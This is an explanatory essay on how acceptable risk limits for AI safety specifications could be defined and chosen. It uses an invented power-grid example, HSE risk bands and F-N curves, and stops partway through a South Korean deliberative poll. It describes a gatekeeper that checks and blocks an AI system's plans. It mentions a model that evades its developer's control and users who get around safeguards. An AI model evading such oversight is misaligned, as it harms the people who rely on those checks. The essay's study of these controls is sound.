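# Setting acceptable risk levels for AI safety specifications by eliciting and combining people's preferences

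## What a safety specification is and why someone must choose the risk level

A safety specification is a precise statement of what an AI system must and must not do, written so that engineers can check the system's behaviour against it. For a system that controls something dangerous, "never cause harm" is rarely a usable rule, because almost every action carries some chance of harm. The specification therefore needs a risk limit, which is the highest probability of a stated harm that it allows over a stated period. Older industries have such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*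 (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the limits from both industries and places the setting of such criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone analyses how large the risk is.

AI has no settled standard for acceptable risk. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly use capability thresholds, which means they add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of skill, for instance at cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues object that skill is only a proxy for risk, because it shows that harm is possible but leaves out much of what makes harm likely, such as who the attackers are and where people deploy the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also identifies a lack of widely agreed criteria for when a risk passes from acceptable to intolerable. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026),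 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI, and the first is "Define the harms and acceptable risks".

### The gatekeeper design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs in which the need for a numerical risk level is plainest. These designs have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that anyone can audit, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats "guaranteed safety by design" as one line of research among several, so these designs are a proposal, not standard practice.

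In one version, a "gatekeeper" stands between a powerful AI system and the equipment it controls. The AI proposes a plan, and the gatekeeper uses the world model to compute how likely the plan is to cause the stated harm. If the gatekeeper can show that the probability stays within the limit, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise the gatekeeper blocks it, and a simpler backup controller can keep the equipment in a safe state.

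In the formal definition, the policy π is the rule by which the AI system turns its observations into actions, and m is the world model. The specification is a function ψ that assigns to each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, which here can be the probability of harm. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system passes if the result lies in "some permissible set". For a risk limit L, that set is every number from 0 to L. The mathematics does not determine L, so people must choose it. Dalrymple and colleagues leave that choice to society, saying that the specification should encode risk criteria that ideally come out of collective deliberation.

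An AI system with an open-ended objective always has a reason to push further. A specification, by contrast, must be something the system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising afterwards. A risk limit has this property because any plan within the limit fully satisfies it. But this also means the system has no reason to reduce risk below the limit, so how much risk it may take depends entirely on where the limit is set.

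### An invented example: power on a regional grid

This example and all its figures are invented. An AI system dispatches power on a regional grid, meaning it decides from minute to minute which power stations run and how much power each produces. Keeping spare stations ready prevents blackouts but costs money. The system has three settings, which differ in how much spare capacity it keeps ready.

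| Setting | Chance of a major blackout in a year | Chance of at least one in 30 years | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | £10m |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 3% | £40m |
| C | 1 in 100 | 26% | £60m |

Three groups have a stake in the choice of risk level. The grid operator keeps part of the saving and is held responsible for failures. Hospitals depend on the supply and gain little from cheaper dispatch. Households get lower bills but lose power when the grid fails.

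The grid is a realistic example. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research, has used it to explain how gatekeepers might be useful. Balancing Britain's electricity supply and demand cost £7 billion over 2022/3 (ARIA, 2024), so even small improvements would be worth a lot.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year, so settings A and B pass and C fails. If the limit were raised to 1 in 100, all three would pass, and the operator could collect another £20m a year by moving from B to C, even though no estimate had changed. Better data on storms might lower the estimate for C to 1 in 300, but the data couldn't settle whether 1 in 300 is acceptable. The limit expresses how much danger people are willing to live with for what they get in return, and two well-informed people can differ on that without either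 being mistaken about the grid.

Estimating a risk also involves judgment, so in practice it can't be fully separated from choosing how much risk to accept. A world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, may return a set of probability distributions where knowledge is limited. The verifier might then report that the yearly chance of a blackout is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, a cautious gatekeeper would refuse the plan and a bolder one might allow it, and choosing between them is again a value judgment.

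The world model can also be wrong. If the chance of a model error is at most ε at each of n steps, then a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a grid modeled in hourly steps (8,760 a year) with ε at one in a million, that guarantee is about 99.1% over a year, so the chance of failure could be almost 0.9%. That is low enough for a limit of 1 in 100 but far too high for 1 in 1,000. A strict limit therefore requires a more accurate model, and people who choose one should know that engineers may not yet be able to show that their model is accurate enough.

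Someone must also decide what counts as harm. In the definition Dalrymple and colleagues offer as a starting point, each outcome gets a value between 0 and 1, and the model contains a default value for what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default when an alternative would have led to a better one. Whether a two-hour evening outage that spares the hospitals counts as harm therefore depends on the default, which someone has to set.

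### Utility, lotteries and risk attitude

Economists and decision theorists analyze such choices using utility, a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a person. When an option's outcome is uncertain, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results to get the option's expected utility. A person who follows expected utility theory chooses the option with the highest total.

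Take two residents of the region, Joan and Imran. Both accept the engineers' probabilities and count each £1m saved as one unit of utility, but Joan values the blackout at −1,000 units and Imran at −10,000. For Joan, the expected utility is 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 for setting A, 40 − 1 = 39 for setting B, and 60 − 10 = 50 for setting C, so she wants C. For Imran, the same calculations give 9, 30 and −40, so he wants B. More engineering data would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about the engineering. On this scale, anyone who values the loss from a blackout at less than about 2,200 units will choose C, anyone who values it at more than about 33,000 will choose A, and everyone in between will choose B.

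Joan and Imran have different risk attitudes, meaning that they weigh the chance of a bad outcome against benefits differently, even if they agree on how likely that outcome is. Economists often use the term more narrowly, for how a person's utility rises with money. Someone for whom each extra pound matters less than the one before will turn down a 50-50 bet to win or lose the same sum.

A hospital manager might instead refuse any setting riskier than 1 in 1,000, whatever it saves. Joan and Imran's scale can't represent this limit with any finite figure for the blackout, because a large enough saving would always outweigh that figure. Some people weigh risk against savings and others set a fixed limit, so a method that records only one of these preferences will misreport the other.

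A lottery is a random choice among options with fixed probabilities. If the operator drew the year's setting with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, the chance of a blackout would be 0.109% and the average saving would be £15m. This is worse than choosing B, which has a slightly lower risk and a much larger saving. An even draw between A and B would give a 0.055% chance of a blackout and an average saving of £25m, a compromise that no single setting provides.

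Elicitation means finding out what Joan and Imran want, by asking them or by watching what they choose. Aggregation means turning their answers into one decision by a stated rule, and the rule can matter as much as the answers. If a third resident puts the blackout at −100,000, the average of the three figures is −37,000. Using the average therefore leads to A, although Joan and Imran both prefer B. Using the median, which is Imran's figure, leads to B.

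All this assumes that people have a risk attitude to find. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) doubt that they generally do. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where no prior standard or consensus exists. In the second case, they argue, mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve the vagueness about what is safe, and the people affected have to deliberate. They borrow from the philosopher Ruth Chang the idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable in importance, but neither is better and they are not equal.

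This objection has some force for the grid. Few households have ever had a reason to consider whether the acceptable risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, so asking them for a number may create the preference it is meant to record. That is a reason not to treat a first answer as final, but a number is still needed, because the gatekeeper will apply some limit whether or not anyone has deliberated about it.

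### The ARIA programme and the ASPAI project

In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4m for research on this problem by two to six teams from the economic, social, legal and political sciences, for up to 18 months. The funding was part of its £59m Safeguarded AI programme, which set out to build gatekeepers under David Dalrymple. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), invited work on tools that representative groups could use to deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk, and on "quantitative bargaining solutions" for cases where stakeholders' goals and tolerance for risk cannot be reconciled. It also invited work on eliciting societal risk curves, which relate the size of an accident to how often it may happen.

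ARIA chose six teams. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists a project on deliberation led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, and "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems" (ASPAI), led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick. Brill works on ASPAI with Niclas Boehmer, Paul Goldberg, Davide Grossi, Jobst Heitzig and Wes Holliday. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. They aim to develop a framework for eliciting and combining people's views on risk thresholds that a gatekeeper could use.

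In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that was to train specialised machine-learning systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway. Nora Ammann then took over as director. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she reports that £18m went to the mathematical tools instead. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme, which ends in late 2027, would turn first to cybersecurity.

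Acceptable risk remains part of the programme after the change. Ammann still lists eliciting and aggregating preferences among the programme's leading concerns, and now explicitly mentions cases where information about people's risk attitudes is partial or uncertain. Energy dispatch is still a possible application. In September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* page included the sociotechnical strand, but the open funding was for cybersecurity. The new priority probably makes the question of acceptable risk less pressing for the programme, because a proof that a firewall blocks every forbidden connection needs no risk limit, whereas a power grid does. The researchers are continuing their work regardless, and Boehmer, Heitzig and Holliday are among the organisers of the next SC4AI workshop, on social choice for AI ethics and safety, in Montréal in February 2027.

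For the invented grid, the region must first define the limit: which blackouts count, over what period, and whether a very large one needs a stricter limit than a small one. It must then decide who has a say and give them a fair chance to learn what is at stake before asking how much risk they accept. Next, it has to work out what their answers mean, since a resident who rejects setting C may simply disbelieve the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, and deal with answers that are vague or missing. To combine the answers, the region could merge individual limits into one number, count approvals and allow vetoes, look for a mixture of settings that everyone can accept, or let the operator, hospitals and households bargain. Engineers can then write the result into the specification and check the dispatch system against it.

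## Defining the risk limit that people will decide on

A risk limit has to specify what may happen, to whom and over how long, as well as how often. Without those details, two people can both agree to "no more than 1 in 1,000" and have quite different things in mind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries and found no good general guidance on how to define one. It concluded that regulators and companies have to settle which risks a limit covers before they can choose the level.

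### What the limit covers

In the grid example, a "major blackout" could mean an evening without power in one town or three days without it across the region. Suppose that of every 100 major blackouts, 89 kill nobody, 10 kill 60 people each and one kills 600 (these figures are invented, like the rest of the example). Setting B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major blackout each year, so its yearly chance of a deadly blackout is about 1 in 9,000. A limit of 1 in 5,000 a year rules out B if it applies to all major blackouts, but not if it applies only to deadly ones.

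How many dangers a limit covers also matters. US rules for rocket launches used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. Koessler and colleagues recount that regulators later replaced these limits with a joint limit of 100 in a million, roughly their sum.

The period a limit covers is just as easy to misread. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour allows an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year a risk of 3 in a million a year, so it is less strict than it looks next to a yearly limit for a power grid. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit companies' planning, but they add that this could miss an attack with a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

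The risk to society also depends on how many systems are in use, so a limit for each system does not by itself limit the total. If 14 regions each ran a dispatch system with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a major blackout, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one such blackout in a year would be 1.4%. A government that wanted 1 in 1,000 for the whole country would have to hold each region to about 1 in 14,000. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), deals with this by defining what the limit applies to. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 guide to its decisions, one "activity" can be all the chemical plant that a company controls on a site, or a whole cross-country pipeline. Without such a definition, a company could divide its site into ten units and apply the full limit to each one.

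The next choice is whether to limit total risk or only the risk that the AI system adds. Suppose the region already has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a major blackout with human dispatchers. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on total risk would let the AI system double that chance, while the same limit on added risk would let the system triple it. Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

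Added risk must be measured against a baseline, and a limit on it can fail if that baseline moves. If engineers compare each upgrade of the dispatch system with the version before it, ten upgrades that each add a risk of 1 in 10,000 will together add 1 in 1,000 without any of them breaking a limit of 1 in 10,000. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls this a slippery slope and considers it especially dangerous for models with openly published weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, because developers cannot effectively withdraw such models. Koessler and colleagues see a related problem with baselines that include competitors' future systems, since every company could then justify its own recklessness by pointing to everyone else's.

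The result depends most on whether the limit protects individuals or the population. If two million people live in the region, the average resident's chance of dying in a blackout at setting C, the riskiest, is about 1 in 17 million a year. HSE treats an individual risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, so C is very safe by that measure. But a resident on a home ventilator, with a 1 in 20 chance of dying in any major blackout, faces a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000. That is five times HSE's upper limit for members of the public, which is 1 in 10,000. Averages can hide this kind of exposure in practice too. HSE put the average risk of death from domestic gas in Britain at about 1 in 1.5 million a year, yet it took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because the danger fell on their tenants.

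Finally, the region has to specify whether the limit applies to the average estimate or to the upper end of the uncertainty range. Raman and colleagues distinguish these two options, and a cautious gatekeeper would require the second.

Once all this is settled, the region could ask its residents to choose X in the following limit: "Compared with human dispatch in 2026, the system must not add more than X to the yearly chance that a blackout in this region kills 50 or more people." A separate limit would protect the most exposed residents.

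### F-N curves

A limit on how often accidents may kill 50 or more people treats 50 deaths and 5,000 alike. Regulators who want to distinguish between them use an F-N curve, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. They draw a limit line on the same graph, and an installation passes if its curve stays below the line everywhere.

HSE proposed one point for such a line. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial activity as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this criterion on a judgment about Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived around a group of industrial installations. After improvements to the site, government ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, so its use for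 a power grid below is only an illustration.

To extend the point into a line, someone has to choose a slope. F-N graphs normally have logarithmic scales, on which a straight line of slope −a through HSE's point has the formula

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)ᵃ

For 500 deaths, 50/N is one tenth. A slope of −1 therefore allows such accidents once in 50,000 years, and a slope of −2 once in 500,000 years. HSE's guide does not specify the slope.

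The slope reflects an attitude to large disasters. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so one accident with 500 deaths counts as much as ten with 50. This suits someone who cares only about the total number of deaths, whether people die together or separately. With a slope of −2, one accident with 500 deaths counts as much as a hundred with 50. People might prefer this because a large disaster overwhelms hospitals or destroys a whole community.

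The slope also affects the average number of deaths. An installation exactly on the line of slope −1 would cause about 0.023 deaths a year through accidents that kill between 50 and 500 people, and another 0.023 through accidents that kill between 500 and 5,000. On the line of slope −2, the figures would be 0.018 and 0.0018, so the larger accidents would add very little to the average.

For the grid, the slope decides the outcome:

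| Setting | Yearly chance of 50 or more deaths | Yearly chance of 500 or more deaths | Slope −1 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Pass | Pass |
| B | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 100,000 | Pass | Fail |
| C | 1 in 910 | 1 in 10,000 | Fail | Fail |

Residents who choose the steeper line give up setting B and its £30m a year. Few of them will have a view on slopes, but they can say whether one disaster that kills 500 people is as bad as ten that kill 50 each, or much worse.

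### Three bands instead of one line

HSE sorts risks into three bands rather than simply into allowed and forbidden. It first set out these bands for nuclear power, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. HSE held that the public ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks, although some experts had objected that numerical risks were too difficult for the public to understand, or that most people only wanted to hear that there was no risk.

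A risk in the top band is unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases. The band begins at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for an individual worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk for the sake of wider society. HSE regards a risk in the bottom band, below 1 in a million per year, as broadly acceptable and does not usually ask for further reductions. Between the two bands, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

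The bands combine two moral ideas. The upper limit gives everyone a right to a minimum of protection, and below that limit, costs and benefits count. HSE considered each idea inadequate alone. A pure right to protection can require decisions to be based on unrealistic worst cases, while pure cost-benefit reasoning sets no limit on the risk that one person may have to bear.

Moving from setting C to setting B would cost £20m a year and prevent about 0.11 deaths a year, or £185m per death prevented. Even if deaths were the only harm that counted, the operator could not argue that this cost is grossly disproportionate, because C puts the ventilator patient in the top band, where that argument is not available. Moving from B to A would cost about £2.8 billion per death prevented. At B the patient's risk is 1 in 20,000, which is in the middle band, so the operator could probably keep B unless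 blackouts did a lot of other damage.

In practice the middle band matters most, because HSE's upper limits "rarely bite". British construction workers, for instance, had a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. The band also requires the operator to reduce risk further even when it is already below the limit, which a gatekeeper's fixed limit does not. But a verifier can hardly check this duty automatically, because what is reasonably practicable changes with prices and technology. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues find the principle vague and think it encourages excessive caution.

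HSE is less firm about large disasters within the middle band. Its *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major accident hazards, quotes the principle that judgments of gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, inspectors do not enforce reductions in purely societal risks. A region that cares mainly about large blackouts would have to state whether its rule is binding.

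### Where the number can come from

Most regulators copy existing limits. Koessler and colleagues found that many use the same limit for individuals, a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million. Limits for large accidents vary much more. In a survey they cite, the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. Extending HSE's point to 1,000 deaths gives 1 in 100,000 with a slope of −1 and 1 in 2 million with a slope of −2, so the choice of precedent can matter much more than the choice of slope. Copying a limit also assumes that the new activity brings similar benefits to the one the limit was set for. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal for this reason, but AI may have no such counterpart.

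Cost-benefit analysis addresses the benefits directly, but Koessler and colleagues found few regulators that had used it systematically. Shipping regulators are an exception. They calculated aviation's economic benefit per death, measured by airlines' revenue, and applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a scientific advance can benefit people who never pay the AI company.

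A third approach, revealed preference, infers what people accept from what they already do. The best-known example is Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and skiing with their benefits, and concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. Households do not choose how the grid operator dispatches power, so Starr's result would suggest a strict limit.

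The inference is weak if people didn't know the risks or had no affordable alternative. A family may live next to a refinery because it couldn't afford to live elsewhere. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues raised this objection in *Acceptable Risk* (1981), a study of the main methods for deciding how safe is safe enough. They found that no method was free of value judgments or adequate by itself. They also argued that people accept options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, rather than the risks themselves.

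This criticism applies to every number in the grid example. A resident may accept 1 in 1,000 because setting A would cost £30m more each year. If cheap batteries later brought A's cost down to B's, the same resident could reject 1 in 1,000 without having become more cautious. A region should therefore record which alternatives people had when they chose the limit, and ask again when those alternatives change.

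Stated preference means asking people directly, as researchers have done with AI experts through the OECD's AI policy observatory and with the Australian public. Only this approach can deal with a technology nobody has lived with, but many people have no settled view to report. Copying and cost-benefit analysis avoid that problem only by letting officials supply the values.

### Risk limits and capability thresholds

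AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do instead of choosing a risk limit. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues argued that year against relying on them alone. They argued that a risk limit concerns the harm itself and uses the same units for different dangers. Without one, a company could unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide after seeing test results that the risk is acceptable after all.

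Koessler and colleagues considered unreliable estimates the main objection to risk limits. Frontier AI has produced little accident data, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One partial remedy is to ask separate assessors about each step towards an attack, so that none of them controls the final figure. Because of these problems, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds.

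Suppose ten criminal groups a year try to black out a region by hacking, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the yearly risk is about 1 in 10,000. People in the region decide that a new AI model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to this risk, which means each group's chance may rise by at most 1 in 10,000. Engineers then look for the level of hacking skill at which the model would raise each group's chance by that much, and this level becomes the capability threshold.

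If the number of groups later doubles, the permitted rise for each group halves to 1 in 20,000, and the capability threshold must be lowered even though the model hasn't changed. A company that tests only the model's skill would not notice that its threshold had become too lax.

Raman and colleagues agree that capability thresholds contain a hidden judgment about acceptable risk, but they have less confidence in numerical estimates, which for rare catastrophes may give a broad range instead of a clear line. They recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds by combining several kinds of evidence and leaving a wide margin, for instance by placing a threshold halfway to the skill of a human expert. For some thresholds, they would also assess a model without counting its safeguards, because users can often get around them.

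How far people can rely on a risk limit depends on how well engineers can estimate the risk. The indirect route is more defensible for a general-purpose model that strangers may misuse in unforeseen ways. A dispatch system does one job on equipment whose failures have been recorded for a long time, so a gatekeeper could apply a risk limit to it directly, at least for ordinary faults, though the risk of sabotage would still be hard to estimate.

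### What laws and companies have fixed by late 2026

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission (2025) published in July, comes close to requiring a risk limit. It covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced models. For each of these risks, companies that sign must normally define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must explain why their use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, they may not proceed until they have reduced it.

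But the Code sets no acceptable probability, and companies may describe a risk as "moderate" instead of giving a percentage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the acceptable level themselves, although they must do so in advance and so cannot relax it just before a release. The Code includes surveys and community consultations as ways to study a model's effects, but it does not require companies to ask the public how much risk is acceptable.

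American rules are more precise about the harm. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines catastrophic risk by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found similar figures in all the US bills it compared, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths. None of these definitions limits how probable such an incident may be. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition in line with California's, under which the risk must be "foreseeable and material". The company also wants developers to publish risk reports every six months and outside evaluators to review them, but it doesn't propose an acceptable risk level for judging the results.

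In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had privately shown to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

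| Rule | Harm | How probable it may be |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's criterion for major industrial sites | 50 or more deaths in one accident | At most 1 in 5,000 a year |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks, mostly in tiers of capability | Each company decides |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No figure; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
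| Anthropic's draft bill | The same, from three listed causes | No figure; the risk must be "foreseeable" and "imminent" |

HSE and the American drafters set nearly the same threshold for the number of victims, but only HSE attached a frequency to it. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills more than 50 people. That is five times the frequency HSE would tolerate from a chemical plant. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to decide whether the same estimate amounts to an imminent risk without a frequency threshold to compare it to.

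## Choosing who decides and running the deliberation

Once a region has worded its limit, it has to choose who will set the number. The EU's Code of Practice leaves the acceptable level to each company, and HSE's criterion for large accidents rests on a judgment by government ministers. On the invented grid, who is chosen could easily decide the result, because the operator, the hospitals and the households have such different interests.

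### Who should have a say

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder, which can include the whole public. This definition does not determine how much say each group should get.

The people most exposed to the risk have a strong claim to take part in the decision, because they could die as a result of it. At setting C, a resident on a home ventilator has a 1 in 2,000 risk of death each year. But a panel made up only of these residents would probably choose setting A however expensive it was, since other people would pay nearly all of the extra cost.

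Random selection from the whole population gives everyone the same chance of a seat and makes it hard for lobbyists to pack the panel, but it misses small groups. If 400 of a region's two million residents depend on a ventilator, about 98% of randomly chosen panels of 100 people would include none of them.

Experts can estimate the risk of a blackout, but they aren't trained to judge how much risk other people should accept. Developers and operators know what safety costs, but they profit from a lax limit. Regulators can compare risks across industries and have to answer for their decisions, though ministers or the companies they oversee may pressure them.

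AI experts favour mixed panels. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The thresholds included limits on risk, capabilities and the computing power used in training.

| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
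| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of all stakeholders | 1.08 |

The experts worried most about conflicts of interest. They agreed that these can influence the setting of thresholds (1.54, the second-highest agreement in the survey). They wanted input from academics (1.43) and the people most affected (1.04) more than from the general public (0.66), and some doubted that the public knows enough to contribute.

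The experts wanted an upper limit on risk (1.25), but the idea of a single threshold for unacceptable risk scored −0.67. They wanted different limits for different harms (1.22) and a second threshold below which a risk is broadly acceptable (0.91), much like HSE's bands. They were neutral (−0.02) about basing limits on people's preferences, but that statement referred to revealed preferences, as in Starr's work, so the score doesn't measure their views on asking people directly.

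The survey is weak evidence of what experts in general think. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, and the respondents were self-selected. Nearly half of those who gave a country lived in the United States or Britain. Academics were the largest group of respondents and also the group whose input respondents valued most. The answers date from September and October 2024, and AI has progressed rapidly in the two years since.

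### Weights and roles

A region could give exposed groups extra weight, for example by reserving 10 of the panel's 100 seats for ventilator patients, which is 500 times their share of the population. They would be heard in every discussion, but they could still lose a vote by 90 to 10. A separate limit on individual risk, or a veto, would protect them better than extra seats.

It could also give the groups different jobs. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) distinguishes between informing a decision, specifying the options and making the decision. On the grid, engineers could estimate the risks, the operator and the regulator could list the workable settings, and a random panel of residents could choose among them after hearing from ventilator patients. This division uses the operator's knowledge without giving it a vote on its own profits. But whoever lists the options keeps a lot of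 power, because residents cannot choose setting A if the operator leaves it out.

Bachmann and colleagues argue that people should decide the weights democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone then has to choose the council, which raises the question of who decides again. An elected body can settle this, preferably by fixing the rules before anyone knows which setting those rules will favour.

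### People who cannot take part

Some of the people at risk live outside the region. If the region's grid is connected to a neighbour's, a blackout can spread across the border. The organisers could invite the neighbours, perhaps in proportion to their share of the expected harm. Distance and language need not prevent this. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision-making* describes Europolis, a three-day deliberation that brought together voters from all 27 countries then in the European Union.

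People who are not yet born can't take part in the deliberation. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that intermediaries, such as advocacy groups or regulators, could represent members of the public who lack technical expertise, and a region could similarly appoint an advocate for future residents. But future residents can't correct or dismiss an advocate who misjudges what they would want.

Another option is to let later generations revise the limit, for instance by holding a new deliberation every five years. This works for a dispatch system, which the operator can switch to a safer setting within a day, but it works badly for decisions that are hard to undo, such as building a nuclear reactor or publishing the weights of an AI model. In those cases, a region could at least refuse to impose a higher yearly risk on future people than its present residents accept for themselves.

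### How a deliberation runs

In a deliberation, a group receives information and has time to discuss it before giving an answer. Members of a citizens' assembly usually write recommendations together. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by James Fishkin of Stanford University, participants privately fill in the same questionnaire before and after the discussion.

South Korea held a deliberative poll on a dangerous technology in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had promised to phase out nuclear power, but two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were already about 30% complete. He halted the work and let a panel of citizens decide whether it should resume. Moon said his government would follow the result "no matter what" (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

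Organisers first select the participants. In Korea, pollsters surveyed 20,006 adults by telephone, with quotas for region, gender and age, and asked who would take part in a follow-up. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) reports that 5,047 volunteered, about a quarter of those surveyed. The organisers drew 500 of them, and 471 stayed to the end. Organisers can skew the selection through the quotas they choose, and quotas cannot fully correct for differences between people who volunteer and people who don't. Of the Korean participants, 69% had attended university.

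The next step is to brief the participants. Participedia, an online archive of public participation, describes a 70-page sourcebook in which each side wrote its own chapter. The organisers reversed the order of the two chapters in half the copies. Experts checked the numbers but not the other arguments. Participants also had about a month to watch video lectures from both sides and send in questions. A briefing can mislead even if every figure in it is correct. On the grid, setting C's risk could appear as 1 in 100 a year or as 26% over 30 years, and the second figure sounds much worse.

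The participants then met for three days. In each of four sessions they heard a presentation from each side, talked in groups of nine or ten for an hour, and questioned the experts. Each group could put one question to each side, which had two minutes to answer. The choice of experts matters, as does the choice of moderators, who can let confident speakers dominate. Participants also had little time to speak. An equal share of each hour was about six minutes, or 25 minutes over the weekend, and the groups spent part of that time writing their questions.

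After the discussion, members of a citizens' assembly draft their recommendations, and whoever writes up the discussion can soften or drop a demand. The Korean participants drafted no recommendations, because the organisers had fixed the questions in advance. The last step is the vote, for which the organisers choose the options on the ballot and the majority required.

### What the Korean participants decided

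In the final vote, 59.5% chose to resume construction and 40.5% to stop it for good. Moon accepted the result. The head of the organising commission said that participants had become "increasingly convinced", and the share in favour of resuming did rise over the three days, from 44.7% to 57.2%, in answers to a question that still allowed people to be undecided. But the share in favour of halting rose as well, from 30.7% to 39.4%, while the undecided fell from 24.6% to 3.3%. The *Perceived Fairness* study also shows how individual people moved. (The percentages differ slightly from its raw counts, probably because of statistical weighting.)

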